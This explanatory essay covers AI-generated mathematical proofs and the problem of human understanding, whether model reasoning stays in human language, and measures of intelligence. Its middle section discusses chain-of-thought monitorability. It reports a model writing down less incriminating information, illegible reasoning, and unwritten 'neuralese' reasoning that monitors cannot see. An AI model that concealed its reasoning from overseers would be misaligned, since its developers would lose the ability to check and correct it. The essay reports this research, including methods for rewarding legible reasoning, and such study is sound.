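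A proof checker such as Lean needs only an argument of the first kind. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a formal proof as one broken into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need five months to read it all, and would be unlikely to learn much about why the theorem is true.

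In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems, as Collas recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through far more cases than a person could. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct, and arose because people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true.

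Thurston also listed many ways to think about a derivative, including as a speed, the slope of a curve, and what the curve looks like when magnified more and more. A proof checker needs only one definition, but mathematicians switch between these ways of thinking to guess what might be true and to explain it to one another.

Machine checking leaves some work for people even if they only want to know whether a theorem is true. Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from accepted rules, but someone has to check that it matches the theorem in the paper. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the October problems, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. Leech and colleagues reported that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired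 14.

A paper can also include claims that its formal proof doesn't cover. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding an exotic sphere, a space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean checked one such space, but the papers also state that infinitely many exist.

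### Three proofs from autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's solution, published in September, is 166 pages long. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) uses an old estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, formalising the paper would take 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. But *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that mathematicians said they weren't learning much from the solution.

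One of the October papers proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns a puzzle in which each variable takes one of *k* colours and each rule links two variables, so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it quickly by choosing a colour for one variable and working out the colours that follow. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard once every colouring breaks at least a few rules. He proposed that, for large enough *k*, no fast method can tell puzzles in which some colouring obeys almost all the rules from those in which every colouring breaks almost all of them, unless fast methods also exist for a wide range of other problems that experts consider intractable.

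Lean checked the proof. Aaronson published the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards such a proof for many years. In her view, the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. When she asked a model what one component of the proof guaranteed, the model had to combine statements from all over the paper.

Moshkovitz also did not recognise one of the proof's ideas. Proofs in this field often write each colour as a long string of bits with a lot of repetition, so that a test can detect errors by checking only a few bits. One standard method, the long code, turns a choice among ten colours into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bits. OpenAI's model had invented a different, recursive code, which Moshkovitz called "alien craziness". Clearer writing would gather the proof's scattered statements, but the code would still be unfamiliar.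 She thought a proof with a more natural code might exist, and that people had a lot to learn from this one. She wrote this on the day of the release, so it is evidence that the proof was hard to follow at first, not that experts could never learn its ideas.

The third proof is about waves. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which implies that a wave can focus very intensely only for a short time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model wrote a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved that conjecture's three-dimensional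 case in 2025.

The local smoothing proof depends on a new auxiliary differential equation. People can take this kind of idea out of a proof and try it on other problems, so it is a better candidate for a new concept than a long calculation would be. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts, including this proof, "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

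Some mathematicians have recognised human ideas in the machine proofs. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that he found the trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The model had applied a known idea in new ways, as AlphaZero did with the chess ideas that grandmasters learned from it.

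Mathematicians have readily admired other AI proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Experts called its method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that a problem's reputation for difficulty can put people off, so an easy solution goes unnoticed until a model finds it.

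### The Fields medallists' declaration

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The solution of a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists complain that AI companies often rush to announce results before anyone has identified the new methods or cited the earlier work behind them. They fear that mass production of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration within five days.

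Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems to gain understanding to those who see understanding as a means of solving problems. He did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their attitude was wrong.

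Gowers agrees that people learn from problems whether or not they solve them. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 1, 7, 19 and 37. Those numbers differ by 6, 12 and 18, which in turn differ by 6. He never found a proof, but he understood such sequences much better when teachers later taught him about them. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, though Gowers did not know this. An existing proof therefore doesn't prevent someone from learning by attempting the problem, although people may have less reason to try once they know a machine has the answer.

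In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have rewarded the number of papers for decades. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what those institutions asked for.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. The startup Axiom Math formalised that proof in autumn 2026 and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, Quanta Magazine reports. But the comparison is inexact, because people wrote the original proof in parts and each part had authors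 who could explain it, whereas there may at first be nobody who can explain any of a new machine proof.

### Turning machine proofs into readable ones

Mathematicians have begun to rewrite AI systems' proofs. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite students, professors and enthusiasts to improve OpenAI's papers, which they describe as sometimes difficult to understand and incomplete in their citations. Mathematicians also rewrite one another's proofs. After a mathematician named Alpöge published a proof that others found unclear, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois wrote a note that streamlined the argument, Quanta Magazine reports.

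OpenAI asked experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to study the results it announced in late October. One result disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which sets a limit on how quickly computers can solve certain logic puzzles. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, are leading the group on that proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Another group, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, is studying proofs about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Gross's group decided to keep the model's manuscripts private while the group's members prepare their own account.

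Aaronson expects this work to be useful in practice, because mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 October results could use them to do many new things. Applying a proof's ideas elsewhere is also a good test of understanding, since someone who has only checked the proof line by line may not know where else its method would work. Aaronson adds that people could leave this task to AI models too, if they were happy to.

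Asimov Press proposes a "translation layer", including systems built to explain discoveries instead of making them. Moshkovitz was already using a general model this way. Such a model can explain a theorem wrongly. A mathematician can ask it for a precise statement and have Lean check that, but it is much harder to check a claim about which idea is the important one.

Ted Chiang imagined the end point of this kind of work in a short story, *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, which Nature published in 2000. In the story, metahumans, people with enhanced minds, make the discoveries and share them in a form that ordinary brains can't take in. Human scientists no longer do original research, and instead interpret translations of metahuman papers and study metahuman devices. Mathematicians in 2026 are in a better position than Chiang's scientists, because the models write in human notation and answer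 questions.

### Proofs from a system that learned from a checker

OpenAI's models learned from a large amount of human mathematics, while DeepMind's AlphaProof learned more from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. DeepMind reported in Nature in 2025 that AlphaProof first trained on code, mathematical text and human-written proofs. It then practised on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had made from roughly a million problems in ordinary language, and Lean scored its attempts. People therefore supplied both its initial training material and the source of its practice problems.

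If this kind of training led away from human ideas, the effect might appear in AlphaProof's solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The hardest problem, which only five contestants solved, was about functions *f* on the rational numbers such that, for every *x* and *y*, at least one of these is true:

- *f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y*
- *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*)

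Contestants had to find the greatest number of different values that *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take for one such function. The answer is two, and a full solution needs an example that reaches it. AlphaProof found *f*(*x*) = 2⌈*x*⌉ − *x*, where ⌈*x*⌉ is *x* rounded up to a whole number. The sum is 0 if *r* is a whole number and 2 if it isn't. A well-known human solution uses 2⌊*x*⌋ − *x*, which rounds down instead. Gowers, who helped to mark the solutions, was impressed that a program could find something so far from obvious. But people had also found the idea, and they can check AlphaProof's function in a few minutes.

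Moshkovitz's recursive code is much stranger, and it came from a model trained on more human mathematics. This counts against the idea that machine proofs are hard to follow because of a lack of human data. The comparison is weak, though, because olympiad organisers choose problems that have short solutions, while experts had failed to resolve the unique games conjecture for more than 20 years. To separate the effects of training and difficulty, researchers would have to give both kinds of system the same theorems and ask specialists to judge the proofs without knowing which system wrote them.

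Whether mathematicians can understand a model's proofs may depend more on how developers score the proofs than on the model's training data. As in the argument from selection, if developers reward a model only for proofs that pass a checker, a clear proof scores no higher than a confusing one, however much human mathematics the model was trained on. Developers could reward clarity too, but a checker can't measure it, so they would need human readers or a model that imitates them.

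The number of proofs would be a problem even if every proof were clear. If each of the 372 October results took three specialists two months to work through, all of them would take 186 person-years. OpenAI announced three more major results within three weeks.

Thurston had seen how one person's burst of new theorems could affect a field. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into thin layers. He wrote them up in a style newcomers found hard to follow, and within a couple of years people began to leave the field. He heard that mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", although he thought many interesting questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the background and his ways of thinking, and other mathematicians then proved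 many theorems of their own.

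## Whether machine reasoning stays in human language

Developers have some reason to want an AI system's proofs to be clear, because people may eventually read them. A model's written chain of thought, however, only has to be usable by the model itself. If developers score only the final answer, training does not reward the model for keeping its reasoning in English or any other human language.

### Why the score is the same in any code

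Suppose a model does sums using three private words, "add", "carry" and "stop". If "add" and "carry" are swapped everywhere the model writes or reads them, its answers and score stay the same. Three words can be paired with three meanings in six ways, and ten words with ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways, but only one pairing in each case reads as English.

If training began from random weights and favoured no code over another, the three-word model would have a one in six chance of ending up with the English code. A model that has learned from human text already has the English code when reinforcement learning begins, and switching to another code that works equally well would not increase its reward. But if its use of a word drifts to a new sense, and it also reads the word in that sense, the reward does not push it back to the old meaning.

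Developers often add something that does. They subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, so that training maximises

E[*R*] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here *R* is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' word probabilities differ. To calculate it, we divide the probability π gave each word it generates by the probability π₀ would have given that word, take the logarithm, add up the logarithms over the text and average the totals over many texts.

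Suppose the original model always gives the right English word a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05. Before multiplying by β, a model that always writes the English word has a penalty of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, per word. A model that always uses a code in which each of the three words stands for a different one has a penalty of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, per word. Over 100 words, with β at 0.001, the total penalties are about 0.01 and 0.30. If both models answer correctly and earn a reward of 1, the model that writes English scores higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.70.

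Pressure for brevity can reverse the result. Suppose the developers also subtract 0.005 for every word, and that a private shorthand needs only 40 words where English needs 100. The English total falls to 0.49. The shorthand loses 0.12 for its strangeness and 0.20 for its length, which leaves 0.68. A model can cut waste, such as false starts, without making its text harder to read. Once the waste is gone, it can save more words only by packing more meaning into each one or by doing more of the work without writing.

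### Languages that agents invent

Networks that cooperate without having learned any human language invent their own codes. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Satwik Kottur and co-authors had two networks play a question-and-answer game. One network saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style. Each property had four possible values, so there were 64 possible objects. The other network had two rounds of questions to work out two of the object's properties. The networks could exchange only symbols with no preset meaning, and both earned a reward if the answer was right.

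With 64 symbols each, the answering network could give every object its own symbol and ignore the questions. This worked in training, but the pair named both properties of new objects correctly only 25.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then allowed three symbols for questions and four for answers, and wiped the answering network's memory between rounds. The pair now had to use symbols for separate properties, much as people use words, and the score on new objects rose to 74.4 per cent. Chance still determined which symbol stood for which colour, as the relabelling argument predicts.

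People could work out these codes because the codes described such a small world. UniReps' *Neural Babel* describes an attempt to build an English translator for another such language, which networks had developed while learning to point out a set of objects to each other.

Invented codes can also lack features that every human language seems to share, such as short words for common things. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Rahma Chaabouni and co-authors trained one network to describe 1,000 items to another, some of which came up far more often than others. The networks gave the most common items the longest messages, because long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart and the speaker faced no penalty for length. When the researchers penalised each symbol, common items got short messages. This made the code statistically more like a human language,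 but no easier for people to read.

The most famous case is Facebook's negotiating bots, which newspapers badly misreported. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and co-authors at Facebook's AI laboratory trained networks on 5,808 negotiations in which pairs of people divided up books, hats and balls. The networks then practised against each other and were rewarded for the value of the items they won. When both networks kept learning, their messages drifted from English. One network wrote that balls "have zero to me", then repeated "to me" several times. The researchers fixed the problem by letting only one network learn, so it had to negotiate with a partner that still used English as people had.

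The team had changed the settings of an experiment because it wanted bots that could negotiate with people, but news reports that July said Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm after they invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, publicly objected to the coverage and pointed out that researchers had studied invented languages for decades. No one had shown that the repeated words were a working code, and they may have been bad English that the reward did not correct.

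### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tried outcome-only training on a large language model. The base model had learned from human text, but DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of how to reason before reinforcement learning began. Fixed rules checked whether the final answer was right and whether the model had kept its reasoning separate from its answer. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 71.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, up from 15.6 per cent before reinforcement learning. Its score rose to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

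R1-Zero's chains of thought were often hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. DeepSeek penalised the model only weakly for departing from the original model. According to the company's later paper in Nature, the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the original model in the formula with the latest version. A penalty like this slows drift but doesn't pull the model back to where it started.

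The company trained DeepSeek-R1, the model it released to the public, by starting with thousands of readable examples and adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language. It reported that this reward slightly lowered performance. In a test on a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, higher than R1-Zero, although it also had other extra training.

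R1-Zero's switching between English and Chinese is weaker evidence for private languages than it may seem. Someone who reads both languages can follow the text, and bilingual people often switch in the same way in conversation. The switching does show that training on answers alone did not keep the model to one language, even though it had started from human writing.

### Whether the strange text does any work

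Some later models have written text that nobody can follow in any language. Excerpts from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, published by OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2025, include phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" among ordinary English sentences. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose used another language model to grade how readable the reasoning of 14 models was. Most of those trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning sometimes produced illegible passages and then gave a clear answer. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. Reasoning was also less legible on harder questions.

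Jose cut the illegible parts from chains of thought and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent, as we would expect if those parts were a private code. But he also had models attempt the same questions repeatedly, and the less legible attempts were no more likely to be right than the clearer ones. If illegible text were a better medium for thinking, the less legible attempts should have been right more often.

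These results can both be true if a passage mixes useful steps with useless text. Cutting the whole passage would remove some of the working, and the remaining steps might no longer follow from one another. Reinforcement learning could produce the useless text by accident, because it rewards everything in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing. Michie's noughts-and-crosses program kept repeating early accidents for a similar reason. Settings such as how randomly the software picks each word can also turn a long text into nonsense. Jose's study is good evidence that training only on outcomes lets readability decay, but it doesn't show whether models have gained a better language in the process.

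A direct test would replace each odd word with a plain word that seemed to mean the same thing, then check whether the model still reached its answer. If it did, people would have a translation. If accuracy collapsed with every substitute they tried, the odd words would have a function that the translators had missed.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A model can also do more without writing anything. Today's language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a stack of blocks and then give a probability for each possible next word. Each block can build on the results of the blocks before it, so the number of blocks limits how many steps can depend on one another before the model has to write something. Writing lets the model go beyond this limit because each new word becomes part of the input for the next pass.

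In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka gives the example of finding two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. A model might try 5 and 5, write down that the product is 25, and then try 3 and 7. The model can use each written result in the next step.

A word carries much less information than a network's internal state. A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries at most about 17 bits, while the numbers inside the network at the same moment might be 4,096 values of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Latent reasoning, which researchers nickname "neuralese", would feed those numbers back into the network in place of a word. The gap in capacity is one reason to doubt that human language is the best medium for a machine's thinking, but the extra capacity helps only if the network learns to use it. *What is neuralese?*, an explainer from September 2026,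 says that nobody has really demonstrated the benefits and that no publicly available model is known to reason fully in this way.

A looped network is a more modest step. It sends the numbers through the same blocks more than once before it chooses a word. Raschka describes several:

- Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 blocks twice, so each word gets 44 rounds of processing from 22 sets of weights. A third pass brought little extra benefit and slowed training.
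- Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 blocks four times, for 192 rounds.
- A 2025 research model with 3.5 billion weights has two blocks at the start, two at the end and four in between that can repeat as often as the user chooses. With 32 loops, that makes 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 rounds.

In the 2025 model, extra loops kept improving results on mathematics and coding after the gains on a test of everyday common sense had levelled off at about eight loops. Another study that Raschka discusses found that looping hardly changed how many facts a network could store but improved its results on multi-step mathematics problems. Looping therefore seems to add reasoning more than knowledge, and reasoning is the part of a model's work that people would most like to read.

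All these networks can still write a chain of thought. Loops add computation between one word and the next, while full latent reasoning would remove the words. The Full-bandwidth transformer, described in an August 2026 paper, comes closer to full latent reasoning by combining each written word with the network's final internal state from the previous step. In one test with a billion-weight model, chains of thought got shorter without loss of accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

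### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used looping, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if the report is true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

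OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the looping. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write down a good deal of its reasoning. If only the number of successive steps mattered, a network twice as deep as GPT-4 would need about 500 words of reasoning for a problem that took GPT-4 1,000. *What is neuralese?* objects that outsiders cannot check the figure and that OpenAI could increase the depth in later models.

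OpenAI released Astra two days after the report. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's reasoning models as trained to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its written reasoning revealed less about what it was doing. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and had more control over what it wrote. OpenAI had seen no evidence that ordinary-looking text carried a hidden second meaning. The overview did not mention looping.

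Raschka thinks Astra probably is a looped network but doubts that this explains the change. He argues that more capable models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses about 80 per cent more text than Sol to reach similar results, yet nobody concludes that Sol is much harder to understand.

Length can't fully explain the decline in monitorability, however. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding Astra significantly less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths". So even when the two models wrote similar amounts, a reader could usually learn less from Astra's output. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to more intelligent models and not to changes in architecture. It also reports that OpenAI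 promised not to accept further decline beyond a limit, but that the company didn't say how it would define the limit.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, investigated the causes by measuring how much models could do without a chain of thought. Base models with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting text, could do more without one. Some changes of architecture also increased this ability, so Korbak's explanation and the worry about looping may both be partly right. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could instead make models better at controlling what they wrote. OpenAI called these measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concluded that written reasoning would become less informative as models improved. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought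 monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence of a strong link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and called on the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models.

The link with perplexity complicates the idea that human grounding keeps reasoning readable. Base models become better at prediction largely by learning from human text, and a lot of that text gives results without the working. To predict a mathematics answer sheet well, for example, a network has to work out the answers internally. Human text gives a model readable words to reason in, but learning that text thoroughly also reduces the model's need to write out its reasoning.

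Reasoning that a model doesn't write out can still be of a familiar kind. A person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56, for example, doesn't write out the additions. To find out what a model does without writing it down, researchers need other tools, such as those that translate its internal activity into text.

### Rewarding readable reasoning

Developers can choose to reward readability, and there is early evidence that this works. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers consider how each design decision affects how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. In December 2026, Bakker and Anwar described in *Monitorability Is Trainable* an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them because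 training had compressed its chain of thought, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also made the reasoning of models without this problem more relevant to their final answers.

Bakker and Anwar measure informativeness by mutual information, which a consistent relabelling leaves unchanged, so a private code that always predicted the answer would be just as informative as English. Their reward can discourage empty or irrelevant reasoning, but something else has to keep the words in their usual senses, such as starting with a model that uses English and penalising it for departing from English. DeepSeek's language reward, by contrast, counts words from the right language, whether or not they make sense together.

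A reward that depends on a reader closes both gaps, because only a code the reader knows will earn it. OpenAI researchers led by Jan Hendrik Kirchner tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only to get primary-school mathematics problems right, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions. Training it to write solutions that a weaker model could check made them easier for people to check too, though the model's accuracy improved less. The weaker model was an effective reader because it had learned ordinary language from people.

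AI agents also have a practical reason to keep using language, since they use it to change themselves. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier self-improving programs had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, where almost every change is useless. A modern agent can read a plain account of what went wrong and rewrite its own instructions, notes or tools. These changes are usually quicker to make and easier to reverse than changes to its weights, and people can read them.

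Words are harder to give new meanings in notes that pass from one model to another than in a private chain of thought. If an agent drifts into a shorthand that only a model with its weights can interpret, its replacement can't use the notes, and neither can other agents or the people who maintain the software. Facebook's researchers relied on the same constraint when they kept one bot fixed. The constraint would weaken if the agents all came from one model and trained together, since they could then drift together. It also doesn't make the other kind of self-improvement readable, in which a system changes its weights and leaves no written account of what it has learned.

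## What makes a capability meaningful

A system can win games or solve problems without leaving a readable account of its reasoning. Whether such abilities are meaningful depends on the standard people use to judge them. One standard makes no reference to people. Another covers only tasks that matter to people and takes account of what the system knew beforehand. A third is whether an observer could keep learning from the system.

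### A score without reference to people

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally well to a person, a dog and a chatbot. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar for guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. An intelligent agent would also notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

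The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

- The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a fixed computer called the reference machine.
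- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts about 1,000 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should continue with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but no examiner would accept that answer.

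*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments. Occam's razor is advice for an agent choosing between explanations, and it doesn't follow that success in a simple world is worth more than success in a complicated one.

The weights also make specialists score badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score lower than a program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. The table helps a little in a great many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

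Under Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, understanding raises an agent's score only if it improves performance. A clever program and an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would get the same score if they did equally well. The purpose of the reward doesn't matter either. A program for chess in which the loser gets the reward is only slightly longer than one for ordinary chess, so an agent also gets credit for skill at losing. By this standard, an AI system could be extremely intelligent even if people couldn't follow what it did or see any point in it.

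Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Human choices still matter because people choose the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments. In Left World, an agent gets a total reward of 1 if its first move is left and 0 otherwise. In Right World, it gets the reward only if its first move is right. One agent, Lefty, always moves left first, and another, Righty, always moves right first.

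Machine A needs 3 bits to describe Left World and 10 bits to describe Right World. Machine B needs 10 bits for Left World and 3 for Right World.

| Reference machine | Weight of Left World | Weight of Right World | Lefty's score | Righty's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| B | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.125 |

Lefty is 128 times as intelligent as Righty on machine A, but the ratio is reversed on machine B, although neither agent has changed.

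Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the same thing can happen when the sum covers every environment. In their example, the machine puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on a single environment, in which the agent's first action leads to permanent reward or to none at all. An agent that happens to choose the right action scores more than 0.999, while every other agent scores less than 0.001, however well it does elsewhere. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

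Changing the machine changes *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, because each machine can run a program that imitates the other. Ten bits make no practical difference when measuring the complexity of a long book, but they change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, which is enough to leave all the other environments with only about 0.1 per cent of the total.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the reference machine, but expected the rankings of highly intelligent agents to be much the same across different simple machines. Leike and Hutter accept that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the reference machine to be simple doesn't help, because measuring its simplicity takes another reference machine. Someone therefore has to choose a machine, and nothing about the agents makes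 one choice correct.

### Learning tasks that matter to people

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of one scale for every kind of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates intelligence from skill. With unlimited practice, a program can master any video game by storing every situation it meets and copying its action from the most similar one, but it will be useless at anything else. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

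For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. Each task contributes

*ω* × *θ* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*).

- *ω* is the value that people place on the task.
- *θ* is the level of skill the system has to reach.
- *GD*, or generalisation difficulty, is the share of a good solution that the system can't get from its starting state or from whatever was enough to succeed in training.
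- *P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that was already in the system at the start.
- *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, relative to the length of the solution. It can exceed 1 for a slow learner that needs the same lesson several times.

The full score averages these contributions over all the tasks and reflects how likely the system is to reach the required skill.

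Suppose two systems reach the same level at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 1.5. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.8/0.4 = 2 for the first and 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 for the second, so the first is four times as intelligent on this task. AlphaZero played 44 million games to master chess, while someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. The comparison is rough because Chollet measures new information instead of counting games, but it shows how a system can be far more skilful than any person without being more intelligent in his sense.

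Chollet argues that a measure of human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience. He defends this by pointing out how specialised people are. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods. They are also biased judges of intelligence. The camouflage of an octopus is complex and highly adaptable, but people rarely see it as a sign of intelligence because they do nothing similar themselves.

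A fair comparison also requires similar starting knowledge. Chollet recommends tests that assume only what developmental psychologists think people know from birth, which covers objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. A system that starts with less, such as one with random weights, can still take such a test, but at a disadvantage.

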